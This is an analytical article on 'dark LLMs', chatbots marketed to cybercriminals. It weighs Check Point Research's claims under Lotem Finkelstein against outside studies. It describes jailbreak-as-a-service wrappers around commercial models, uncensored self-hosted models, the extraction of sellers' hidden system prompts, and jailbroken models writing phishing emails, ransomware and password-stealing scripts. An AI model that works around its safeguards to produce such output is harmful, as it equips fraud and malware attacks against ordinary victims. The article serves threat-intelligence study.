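# Lotem Finkelstein on dark LLMs and jailbroken models sold to cybercriminals

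## What are dark LLMs, and who is Lotem Finkelstein?

Lotem Finkelstein leads Check Point Research, the threat-intelligence unit of the security company Check Point. In April 2025 the unit warned of a growing trade in chatbots for criminals, sold under names such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and GhostGPT. Fifteen months later it called such products technically weak and said their market had risen and then fallen, while criminals did more with mainstream models.

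A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes prose and code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Model providers, the companies that develop LLMs or offer access to them, try to prevent harmful use with safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter what goes in and out, monitor accounts and ban abusers. A dark LLM is a chatbot that its seller markets to criminals as free of these safeguards. The term refers only to how the chatbot is marketed, and it is often unclear which model the chatbot runs on.

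Finkelstein took over Check Point's threat intelligence department in 2018, according to the speaker biography in InfoconDB's *Lotem Finkelstein*. Finkelstein signed the introduction to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) as director of the unit, and that of its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) as vice president. The unit's researchers read criminal forums and Telegram channels, take malware apart and investigate break-ins. Check Point sells security products, so it gains when customers worry about attacks. That makes a verdict playing down one threat somewhat more believable than the usual vendor warning, although the unit gave stronger warnings about other criminal uses of AI in the same report.

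The signed introductions and the quotations in the press are Finkelstein's personal statements. The body of each report, including its findings, is the work of Check Point Research, the unit Finkelstein leads. Finkelstein's own words barely touch on dark LLMs. The 2025 introduction lists "the jailbreaking and weaponization of LLMs" among the topics to come. The 2026 introduction does not mention the criminal chatbots at all, and the harsh judgement of them that year is the unit's. The closest thing to a personal verdict is a remark quoted in BetaNews' *Cybercriminals lure LLMs to the dark side* when the first report came out, that "some underground services have become more advanced". Finkelstein then moved straight on to AI replicas of real people.

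Check Point Research was following criminal use of chatbots before anyone sold a dark LLM called WormGPT. Its report *OPWNAI*, published on 6 January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, describes forum users who were already trying the chatbot for malicious code. One had used it to write a program that searches a computer for documents and images and sends copies to the attacker. Another posted an encryption tool, said it was the first script he had ever written, and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. A third showed how to build part of the payment system for an illegal online marketplace. The researchers checked the first two scripts and found that the file stealer worked as claimed, but the encryption tool would need fixes before it could be used as ransomware. They called the tools "pretty basic", thought it too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become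 a favourite tool of criminals, and said they would keep watching.

### What a buyer may get

The usual product is a wrapper, which passes the customer's requests to someone else's model. The customer types into a Telegram bot or a web page. The seller's software adds its own standing instructions, typically including a jailbreak (an input or setting that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), and forwards everything to a commercial model through an account the customer never sees. The answer comes back under the seller's brand. Buyers mostly pay for convenience, since the seller finds a working jailbreak and replaces it when the provider blocks it. Researchers call this trade jailbreak-as-a-service. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it was the dominant form of the business.

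A wrapper can still be worth the money to a criminal. In *Hype vs. Reality*, an earlier survey from August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini looked at a $10 tool called Evil-GPT. A forum user who claimed to have tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI access key, which meant it was a wrapper around ChatGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini pointed out that it might still be a bargain if the key belonged to somebody else's account and the jailbreak was up to date.

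Other sellers start from an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, modify and run. They may train it further on material they choose, or take a version with the refusals already removed. If they also run it on their own hardware, no provider can see the requests or close the account. The drawback is lower quality. Uncensored models were free to download in 2025, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judged none of them as powerful as the adapted version of Google's Gemini that they believed Xanthorox, a $300-a-month criminal service, ran on.

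Some buyers get nothing. In 2025, researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, tried to get access to FraudGPT from its seller on Telegram. After long negotiation, the seller gave them a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack" for the product's own login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and several other would-be customers confirmed that the seller had cheated them in the same way. Scammers can also use a fake tool to steal more than the fee. Check Point Research suspected that HackerGPT Lite, which looks like an AI tool for hackers, was a phishing site set up to steal from its users. In November 2026, Check Point Research described advertising hidden in a jailbreak package aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

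These products look much alike to customers. Each offers a chat window and promises no restrictions, and a working wrapper produces forbidden text just as a modified open-weight model does. Asking the chatbot what it is reveals little, because the seller writes the instructions that tell it how to describe itself. Sellers also have reasons to mislead, because a "custom" model sounds more private and durable than a borrowed one. Xanthorox's operator insisted that the service ran on local machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it sent requests to one or more mainstream models and disguised where they went.

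Screenshots are poor evidence too. Analysts at the security company LevelBlue examined screenshots in an advertisement for "WormGPT v2" and could not rule out that they were fake, because they had no copy of the product to compare them with. Even researchers with access to a working chatbot have sometimes been unable to tell which model it used, as with GhostGPT. Ordinary buyers have less information than these researchers and nobody to complain to.

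### WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known dark LLM, was sold openly for about two months. Its developer, who went by "Last", announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, and began selling it there in June. The advertisements promised unlimited message length, memory of earlier conversation, properly formatted code, privacy, and help with "everything blackhat related that you can think of" ("blackhat" is forum slang for criminal hacking).

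WormGPT became famous in July, when the email-security company SlashNext gained access and published an account by Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker. According to Kelley's account, reprinted in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), the tool used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and its author had "allegedly" trained it on malware-related data that he would not disclose. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and Kelley called the result "remarkably persuasive". This is thin evidence for the alarm that followed, because SlashNext published only one email, did not compare it with what ChatGPT would have written, and did not measure whether it fooled anyone. SlashNext was also selling a product to block such emails.

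Sellers' claims tend to be repeated as facts. In the 2023 text, the tool "presents itself as" a blackhat alternative to GPT models, but in Varonis' *WormGPT*, a later version of the article on another security company's site, it "is" one.

The fullest account of the business comes from an interview with the developer by Krebs on Security (2023), published on 8 August. He said the service had roughly 200 paying customers and had used the six-billion-parameter version of GPT-J since its launch (parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). He conceded that it showed "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", and credited its large dataset for any advantage it had. By then he was restricting subjects such as ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. But he was still telling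 customers on the forums that its malware would almost certainly evade most antivirus programs. Sales stopped the day the interview was published, and the developer blamed excessive media exposure.

Sources disagree about what WormGPT was. Check Point Research wrote in 2025 that its maker had created it by jailbreaking ChatGPT. The accounts from 2023 all point to GPT-J, and the developer told forum users that he did not rely on ChatGPT jailbreaks, which he considered unreliable. His word alone is weak evidence, but Sancho and Ciancaglini also thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model that anyone had offered on Hack Forums. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported that Trend Micro had found no second one by May 2024. GPT-J is the better-supported answer, and Check Point Research may have been describing a later product that borrowed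 the name.

### FraudGPT and GhostGPT

FraudGPT appeared on Telegram on 22 July 2023, while WormGPT was in the news. The security company Netenrich described it within days. Gately (2023) covered the discovery on 25 July in *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks*. Netenrich's *FraudGPT* reproduced the seller's list of features, which included phishing pages, "undetectable malware" and finding websites where stolen payment cards would work. The list ended with "3,000+ confirmed sales/reviews", which is hard to believe for a product three days old, unless the seller was counting earlier sales of other goods. Netenrich worked from the promotional material and did not report using the chatbot.

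Sancho and Ciancaglini found FraudGPT that same month on a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel, at less than half the price Netenrich recorded. The channel's administrator claimed to be only a reseller and also offered three other chatbots: DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. All four had vanished from the channel by August. The two researchers found no proof that any of them worked, and doubted that anyone would have paid to develop four separate models at once. They guessed that the services, if they existed, passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

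GhostGPT came to notice a year and a half later, in Abnormal Security's *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (23 January 2025). Its selling point was that customers could pay, open a Telegram bot and start typing, without having to find a jailbreak or install a model. The seller also advertised quick answers and, as ITPro's *Hackers are using a new AI chatbot to wage cyber attacks* noted, a strict no-logs policy. If GhostGPT was a wrapper, that policy could cover only the seller's own records, since the provider of the underlying model would still receive the requests.

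Abnormal Security's researchers asked GhostGPT for a phishing email imitating Docusign, the electronic-signature service, and got a convincing template. They could not establish which model had written it, but said GhostGPT probably used either a jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-weight model. They cited thousands of views on criminal forums as evidence of its popularity, though views don't measure sales. Abnormal, like SlashNext, sells protection against malicious email.

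### A name for hire

After WormGPT closed, other people reused its well-known name. On 26 October 2024 a user of BreachForums, another criminal forum, announced a new WormGPT, and a different user advertised another on 25 February 2025. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, traced both to existing models from established AI companies and concluded that "WormGPT" had become a brand name for uncensored chatbots in general. From about 27 September 2025 somebody was selling "WormGPT 4" through a website and a Telegram channel. According to Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, its developers would not tell customers whether it was a jailbroken version of another model.

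Ciancaglini and Sancho called the chance that any of these newcomers shared anything with the original "vanishingly small". They also found a WormGPT-themed website seeking investors for a "next-generation" model, and were suspicious of its claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 of them. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes most labels ending in "GPT" as disposable by June 2026, with sellers dropping them to escape a takedown or to start afresh after a service had failed its customers.

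The advertised prices give some idea of what sellers thought they could charge.

| Product | First sold or reported | Advertised price | Model underneath | Price recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | €100 a month, €550 a year, €5,000 for a private installation | GPT-J, by the developer's account | Sancho and Ciancaglini |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | $200 a month to $1,700 a year; $90 a month from a reseller | Unknown, possibly none | Netenrich; Sancho and Ciancaglini |
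| GhostGPT | January 2025 | $50 (a weekly rate, according to one minor source) | Jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-weight model | ITPro |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year, $220 for life | Undisclosed | Unit 42 |

Permanent access to WormGPT 4 thus cost about as much as two months of the original. Lifetime access is odd to sell if every answer costs the operator money. Sancho and Ciancaglini noticed this in 2023, when DarkGPT was offered for a single payment of $200, and took it as a hint that the buyer would get a jailbreaking script and no continuing service. A similar explanation is possible for WormGPT 4, since its sellers offered the full source code. They may also have expected to be in business only briefly.

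## How real did Finkelstein's reports judge these tools to be?

In its first AI Security Report, in April 2025, Check Point Research mostly accepted sellers' claims about dark LLMs. It described "specialized malicious LLM models explicitly tailored for cyber crime" and presented WormGPT as able to write phishing emails, malware and scripts for manipulating people. It called GhostGPT, FraudGPT and HackerGPT part of a "new wave" of such models. It also thought the products were improving, since dark models evolved along with mainstream ones.

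Even then, in the same chapter, the unit named ChatGPT and OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses its models), rather than dark LLMs, as the most popular choice among cybercriminals, with Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude gaining ground. Some of the criminal software it described also used mainstream models. GoMailPro, a $500-a-month tool for spam and phishing, had added ChatGPT in 2023, and X137, a console for automating Telegram conversations, used Gemini. The unit was therefore largely repeating itself when it ranked mainstream models first in 2026, but it had changed its mind about how good the dark LLMs were and how much they mattered.

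In a 2025 post on the company's blog, Check Point Research described the theft and resale of AI accounts, then called the rise of dark LLMs "even more concerning". Fifteen months later, it counted stolen accounts as part of the most common route to AI and said the market for dark LLMs had declined.

Finkelstein's own words in 2025 were more general. In the signed introduction, Finkelstein wrote that "AI threats are no longer theoretical" and that criminals both use AI to strengthen their attacks and target the people and organisations that adopt it. These claims would be true even if nobody had ever sold a working dark LLM.

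The full launch statement, in Security Solutions Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* (2025), emphasises "the rise of digital twins", Finkelstein's term for AI replicas that mimic a person's thought and behaviour as well as their face and voice. The remark about more advanced underground services is only a concession at the start of that sentence. FraudGPT and WormGPT appear only in the company's text below the quotation, where the last of four findings lists them as "custom-built Dark LLMs". That description fits badly with the report itself, in which the unit traced WormGPT to a jailbroken ChatGPT.

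### The evidence in 2025

The report's pages on dark LLMs contain four main pictures of criminal products: a chatbot called Onion GPT on the anonymity network Tor, a Telegram advertisement for WormGPT, a list of HackerGPT's capabilities from a crime forum, and the website of HackerGPT Lite. These are good evidence that people were advertising such products but poor evidence that the products worked, because the researchers described no tests of them and printed no samples of their output. The researchers went further with AI systems for telephone fraud, quoting a conversation with a seller and describing sample calls in Russian and Spanish.

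Check Point Research did give one concrete example of use. Its *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), a summary published on 30 April, describes a criminal using a chatbot called DarkGPT to search data that malware has stolen from victims' computers. Asking questions in plain language makes it quicker to find passwords and access keys worth exploiting. This use is plausible, but it is closer to searching a database than to writing malware, and it shows little about whether a criminal model does the job better than an ordinary one.

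It is unclear which WormGPT the unit meant when it wrote of a jailbroken ChatGPT. It called the model "notorious", which suggests the original. But the picture beside the claim shows a Telegram channel selling subscriptions. The original's developer sold it on Hack Forums, and it had closed twenty months earlier. The unit also quoted the slogan "ultimate hacking AI", whereas the forum post of June 2023, reproduced in SOCRadar's *WormGPT: The Blueprint for Malicious AI* (2026), called the product "The biggest enemy of the ChatGPT". The pictured advertisement, at least, was probably for a later product with the same name.

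Even on that reading, the claim remains doubtful. Simonovich found that two later tools with the same name ran on Mixtral and Grok. Some other imitator may well have used ChatGPT. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, reports that many of the criminal chatbots on sale in late 2023 answered illegal requests with disclaimers that showed they were jailbroken ChatGPT. Perhaps the unit saw a current advertisement, knew how such products usually worked, and associated both with the famous name. The distinction matters to model providers because OpenAI can cut off a product that depends on ChatGPT, but nobody can take GPT-J back from the people who have downloaded it.

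The blog post also lists HackerGPT Lite first among the dark LLMs, but in the report the unit classed it as a fake AI platform and suspected it was a phishing site aimed at cyber criminals. The report's list of dark LLMs includes HackerGPT, without the "Lite", so whoever wrote the blog post may have confused the two names.

### The change of view in 2026

Check Point Research first made the harsher judgement in passing, in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), published on 29 March. The researchers reported that a few people running models on their own machines had begun offering to produce forbidden output for others, but doubted that this would become a lasting business, because earlier dark LLM services had "largely failed to deliver on their promises". They did not say which services they meant or how they had measured the failure. *The Agentic Era Arrives* (2026),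 Check Point's blog version of the digest, repeats the judgement without adding evidence.

In May, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) linked these services to less skilled criminals. Forum users were still debating whether to choose commercial models, dedicated jailbreak services or self-hosted models, and the researchers took this debate to reflect "the lower-skill end of AI adoption". More advanced criminals combined different models depending on the task.

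The full verdict came in July, in the second annual report. Check Point Research compared three routes by which attackers get access to AI.

| Route | The unit's judgement | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, through ordinary or stolen accounts | "the most common route in practice" | Simple to use, and more capable than self-hosted models |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | "more aspirational than practical" | Worse results, more mistakes, expensive hardware |
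| Services built for crime | "peaked and then declined" | Weak technology, low-skill buyers, a ruined reputation |

In the March digest, forum users put the cost of self-hosting at $5,000 to $50,000 and the training time at three to twelve months, and admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". The digest also cites an evaluation from RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source security research project. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while local models were "often broken".

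The same problems help explain why dark LLMs disappointed their buyers. A seller who self-hosts gets the same weak models and pays the same hardware bill as anyone else. Sellers of wrappers depend on jailbreaks instead, and Check Point Research found early in 2026 that these were becoming harder to get. People looking for Claude jailbreaks heard that the easy public ones were gone and new ones were costly to develop because the accounts eventually got banned.

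The unit based its judgment that the products were poor on "underground users' reports". These reports are better evidence than the 2025 advertisements, because a disappointed customer has less reason to mislead than a seller does. But rival sellers post on the same forums, and the unit did not quote the complaints or describe any test of its own. It did link to an article by SOCRadar, which had bought access to a bot sold under the WormGPT name and tested it. SOCRadar found the bot "mediocre at best", although it produced a functional phishing page.

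The unit's timeline is harder to accept. It placed both the rise and the fall of the market within "the past year", roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026, but gave no count of advertisements, sales or customers. Its own March digest had already described the failure of dark LLM services as a past event. SOCRadar describes forum threads in which users dismissed such products as "cash grabs" after the wave of late 2023. A series of short booms, each ending in disappointment, fits this record at least as well as a single rise and fall.

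The ranking also depends on what investigators can see. Check Point Research acknowledged that much of what it knew about the abuse of commercial models came from the companies that run them, which can monitor their own customers. Nobody can monitor the users of a self-hosted model in this way. The unit warned in March that the most capable criminals leave few traces on open forums, and in May that attacks through self-hosted models or stolen accounts may not be recognised as AI-driven. Self-hosting may therefore be more common than it looks. Dark LLMs are probably undercounted less, because their sellers have to advertise and their customers complain where researchers can read it.

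The decline was also narrower than the phrase "rise and fall" suggests, applying only to branded chatbots for general criminal use. Even among these, the unit noted that cheap new ones kept appearing, such as DIG AI on Tor. Jailbroken AI stayed on sale in other forms. The July report mentions ready-made jailbreak kits for coding tools. In May, Check Point Research had described EvilTokens, a phishing platform that criminals can rent with the models and jailbreaks already built in, so customers need no knowledge of AI and never see the jailbreak.

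Two months after the July verdict, the unit was again describing growth. Check Point's *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表* (2026), a Japanese press release about the unit's July–August digest, reports an expanding underground market in access to AI and in ways around safeguards. Criminals on the forums were becoming more interested in continuing access than in one-off jailbreaks. A working dark LLM offers continuing access, so the demand had evidently outlasted the brands. The release also warns that criminals use AI as a sales pitch for their services as well as a tool, which would have been useful to know in 2025.

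### The 19,000 customers

The figure of 19,000 customers is the weakest part of the July verdict. Check Point Research said the reputation of dark LLMs "hit bottom" after a breach of "WormGPT itself" revealed the payment details of over 19,000 "paying customers". Check Point linked to the SOCRadar article, which makes a more modest claim. On 10 February 2026 a BreachForums user posted what they said was the full user database of wormgpt.ai, a site on the ordinary web. SOCRadar found no verifiable connection between the site and WormGPT's original developer. It thought such sites were probably either wrappers or scams that took payment for nothing.

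Earlier accounts were more careful still. SOCRadar's *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected* attributed the claim to the forum post and gave a count of "users", whose records included email addresses, subscription details and "payment-related data". Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* relayed a report by the news site Cybernews describing the payment data as metadata about payment methods. The operators had not confirmed the breach, but the published sample looked consistent with real user records.

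So the leak may well be genuine. But by July the unit was describing the alleged leak as established, a site that had borrowed WormGPT's name as "WormGPT itself", and the site's users as paying customers. The last change came partly from SOCRadar, whose April article also refers to the victims as people who had paid.

Even a confirmed leak would not clearly support the unit's case. It would show that the operators were careless with customers' data, which might put buyers off, but not that the chatbot was bad at writing malware. And 19,000 paying customers would be nearly a hundred times the roughly 200 that the original WormGPT's developer claimed, which would suggest strong demand. If most of the 19,000 opened an account out of curiosity and never paid, the figure is a poor measure of the market.

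### Finkelstein's warning about expertise

There appears to be no interview or talk on record in which Finkelstein names WormGPT, FraudGPT or GhostGPT. His colleague Oded Vanunu, Check Point's head of products vulnerability research, has discussed them in a talk that the company advertised with a "spotlight on WormGPT and FraudGPT". Finkelstein's statements in 2026 are about AI attacks in general. In TechIntelPro's *Check Point 2026 Report* (2026), for example, he says AI is changing "the mechanics of cyber attacks, not just their volume".

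The strongest of these statements came with the second annual report. "The expertise barrier that separated capable attackers from the rest is disappearing," Finkelstein said in Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), a press release of 13 July. Finkelstein was talking about AI as a whole, so the statement is consistent with the unit's low opinion of dark LLMs, whose sellers had promised to remove that same barrier. The unit's main examples involve mainstream products rather than dark LLMs. One person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and GPT-4.1, and another used a commercial coding tool from ByteDance to build VoidLink, an advanced malware framework, in under a week.

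It is less clear whether the barrier is really disappearing. Finkelstein's signed introduction says only that it "has been compressing steadily". The unit did judge that FunkSec, a ransomware group it studied in late 2024, had probably used AI to help a fairly inexperienced developer write an encryption tool beyond their ability. But VoidLink's developer already had deep security knowledge and planned the work like a professional software project. Most of the forum users Check Point Research observed early in 2026 simply asked a model for malware, as if typing into a search engine, and got unsophisticated results. The administrator of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen built a management tool in three days with AI's help, but still cautioned the other members that "you still need to understand what you are doing". Judging by these cases, AI had done more for people who already had some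 skill than for the beginners who made up most of the market for dark LLMs.

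## Does outside evidence support that judgement?

Outside research largely supports Check Point Research's low opinion of dark LLMs, but offers much less support for the unit's claim that their market rose and then fell. Some researchers also disagree with its view that self-hosting is mostly an aspiration. All three judgements come from the unit, not from Finkelstein personally.

The evidence comes from advertisements, forum posts, hands-on tests and investigations of real attacks. An advertisement shows only what a seller thinks will sell, and a forum post shows only what one user thinks or wants others to think. A test shows what a product can do, but only an investigation can show whether criminals use it, and investigators often cannot tell which AI tool an attacker used.

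### What sellers advertise

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study by Indiana University academics, has the fullest count of the early market. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 AI services. The number of advertisements grew from two to twelve in July and August 2023, when WormGPT was in the news.

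Advertisements were a poor guide to which services worked. Of the 25 advertisements, 24 were still up in March 2024, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working in January, when OpenAI retired the old models they relied on.

The researchers also traced some of WormGPT's income. Two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some customers may have received nothing, because the payments continued for five weeks after the developer stopped selling. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access to any of them.

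By the end of 2025, fewer new brands were appearing. Ciancaglini and Sancho described a market consolidating around a few longer-lasting sellers, nearly all offering jailbreak-as-a-service, but they also said the market "continues to thrive, showing no signs of slowing down". In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence analysts also judged that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Check Point Research's claim in July 2026 that the market had peaked and declined within the past year, unless most of the decline came after December 2025.

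There is some evidence that dark LLMs have declined. In *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review, the security company ReliaQuest lists the kinds of model that criminals choose between and adds that dark LLMs now feature "less often", but it gives no counts. In June 2026, Rapid7 called the market volatile and prone to hype but said the demand was real, and found that monthly subscriptions were increasingly common in the middle tier. New products were also still arriving. In April, a forum user announced Apex AI, a tool for "carding, hacking, and malware creation" (carding is fraud with stolen payment cards). A decline is possible, but nobody has published figures that would establish it.

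Prices offer better support for the unit's view of quality. ReliaQuest found a WormGPT copycat advertised at $15 or $50 a month. On the same underground market, a seller asked $140, and later $600, for accounts on programmes that AI companies run for vetted security professionals, and one forum user claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were genuine. Still, if these prices are any guide, criminals value looser access to a leading model far more than a chatbot sold under a name like WormGPT.

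### What forum users say

Criminals doubted dark LLMs from the beginning. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (November 2023), analysts at the security company Sophos read four forums and found eight products besides WormGPT and FraudGPT. Some users were keen, and a moderator gave the $10 Evil-GPT a good review, but others accused the sellers of fraud. One person tried the demo of XXXGPT, a $90-a-month service, and found that it still refused requests. When WormGPT's developer announced its closure, they played the product down again, saying that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better.

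AI was a minor subject on those forums at the time. Two of the four had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency. But Exploit, an elite Russian-language forum, opened an AI section in March 2025, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes AI as a prominent topic in 2026, with criminals advertising for prompt engineers. The doubts persisted, however, and Sophos noted that sellers were using AI as a marketing label. One seller had connected an established hacking tool to Claude, which made the tool more convenient but gave it no new method of attack.

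*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is the most detailed study of what forum users think of particular products. It covers 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. Users mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 came up only once or twice. WormGPT had 13 mentions, FraudGPT nine and GhostGPT three, while ChatGPT had 32. Users dismissed many of the criminal products as scams or as jailbroken mainstream models sold under another name. Nearly a third of the discussions showed a high level of technical knowledge, so the sample was not limited to beginners.

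Interest in these products continued into mid-2025. Discussion of the market for criminal AI tools and services made up about 23% of the themes the researchers coded, compared with 24% for the misuse of mainstream AI. But these figures measure discussion, not use, and some of the discussion came from people who had only read the news. In January 2025, a user of the forum XSS asked whether GhostGPT existed after seeing reports about it everywhere but failing to find the product.

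Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and messages. According to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, they examined 97,895 discussions from after ChatGPT's release and read 3,203 of them closely. They classed 97.3% as not about using AI for crime. Posts about dark LLMs were mostly requests for free access and complaints that the tools did not work.

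Hughes and colleagues also suggest why beginners, the obvious customers, gain so little. Cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts, stolen templates and rented services, so novices rarely need to write code to attack somebody. A chatbot's mediocre malware competes with tested malware already in circulation. New users also come to forums for company and status, which a chatbot does not provide. The researchers found little sign that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. That counts against Finkelstein's statement that the expertise barrier is disappearing, at least for the ordinary forum users they studied.

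Forum evidence has serious limits. Dupont and colleagues warn that an unknown number of the posts they read came from police or security analysts posing as criminals. Real criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, since a widely known trick loses its value and attracts attention. Check Point Research made the same point about its own work. Users can also be confidently wrong. In May 2025, one told others that the original WormGPT had just passed requests to ChatGPT, although the better evidence points to GPT-J.

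These limits matter more for private models than for dark LLMs, which have to be sold in the open. If a dark LLM worked well, some customers would probably post good reviews publicly, as they do for other criminal services. Such reviews are scarce, which is reasonable evidence that the products on sale don't work well.

### What the products do when tested

Lin and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They bought seven services, got free samples of two more, and gave each the same 31 malicious requests three times. Depending on the service, between 5% and 67% of the answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled, meaning a computer could at least turn it into a runnable program. The more expensive services did not give better results.

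The services then wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a real call-centre system. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of the services' exploits did work against practice software that is deliberately easy to attack.

The services did little better at phishing. The researchers showed emails to 83 adults in the United States, who recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails but 69% of ordinary phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 was released. This is stronger evidence than the single persuasive email that made WormGPT famous. The test was still artificial, because the researchers removed sender addresses and links, and the participants were suspicious enough to flag more than a third of the harmless emails.

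All of this describes 2023, when most of the nine services ran on GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models. A wrapper improves whenever its seller switches to a better model, and by 2025 sellers had done so. Simonovich gained access to the two Telegram chatbots sold as WormGPT that turned out to run on Grok and Mixtral. When asked, both wrote a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer.

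Simonovich identified the models by getting the chatbots to output their sellers' hidden instructions. One chatbot's output showed that it ran on Grok, and its seller soon added instructions to prevent such leaks. The other's instructions included a line forbidding it to answer as the standard Mixtral model. Sellers have little reason to put false clues in text that customers are not supposed to see, so the hidden instructions are better evidence than a chatbot's ordinary description of itself. Simonovich did not measure the quality of the output, but the findings show that neither seller had built a model. Customers might not care, since the Telegram channel for the Mixtral version had about 7,500 members.

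Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, too, relied on jailbroken commercial models, although it was advertised as independent. Google can see the requests that reach its own models, so its account helps confirm what Ciancaglini and Sancho had inferred without that access.

The most favourable results come from Unit 42's tests of two products in late 2025. WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline and a working script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer, with an option to send data to the attacker. KawaiiGPT, a free program on the code-sharing site GitHub, took less than five minutes to set up. It wrote a phishing email in a bank's name and scripts for moving from one Linux computer to another and stealing saved emails.

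These products answered requests that a mainstream chatbot should refuse, but it is less clear how well they worked. Unit 42 described the ransomware script as "rudimentary" in its captions, and its analysts acknowledged that the Linux script offered nothing very new. They did not report testing any of the code against antivirus software or comparing it with a mainstream model's. The Linux script also logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker would already need a valid login.

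Unit 42 described WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as "purpose-built models", although WormGPT 4's developers would not say what it ran on. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that KawaiiGPT was a wrapper around commercial models including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

### What investigators find in real attacks

Investigators have found plenty of AI in real attacks but little sign of dark LLMs. In 2023 Sophos wrote that it was unknown how much WormGPT had helped any real attack. The company later reviewed its own casework from July 2025 to June 2026 for *Fake AI, real malware*. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and the review confirmed 34 of them. In nearly all of those, criminals had set up fake versions of products such as Claude and ChatGPT to spread malware to people looking for the real ones.

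This shows how easily a loose label can exaggerate a threat, but it cannot rule out the use of dark LLMs. Sophos sees what happens on its customers' computers, and an email that a criminal had polished with a chatbot would carry no reliable sign of that, let alone of which product was used.

Malware that contacts an AI model while running leaves better evidence, because investigators can often see which model it calls. Ciancaglini and Sancho listed five such programs known by the end of 2025. They used models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or models hosted on the public repository Hugging Face. The sample is very small, and one of the five was a university prototype, but the developers needed a model they could depend on, and none of them chose a dark LLM.

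Evidence that AI in general matters to attackers is stronger. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on investigations and data from more than 625,000 customer organisations, concluded that AI was speeding up attacks but had not yet produced new types of attack. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI, based partly on break-ins its staff had investigated and on misuse of Gemini. Both reports are compatible with Check Point Research's view that criminals were getting more from mainstream models.

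### The case for greater alarm

Unit 42 drew a much more worrying conclusion from its tests than Check Point Research did from forum complaints. It called unrestricted LLMs "a new baseline for digital risk" and wrote that they let novices carry out operations that once required knowledgeable hackers.

Unit 42 and Check Point Research disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Unit 42 asked what a beginner could do with WormGPT 4 that they could not do alone, while Check Point Research compared dark LLMs with the other AI that criminals could get. A product can be useful to a beginner and still be a poor alternative to a stolen ChatGPT account. But Unit 42 went beyond its evidence when it wrote that its analysis "confirms" active use by attackers. It showed what WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT would write and counted their Telegram audiences (571 subscribers and 180 members, respectively),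 but it did not describe an attack that had used either product.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents a harder challenge. The company says it recorded more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026. Its analysts describe criminals who run custom-trained or jailbroken models on private machines to write malware, phishing messages and working exploits. These criminals no longer need to buy a service or ask for help on a forum, so defenders lose sight of them.

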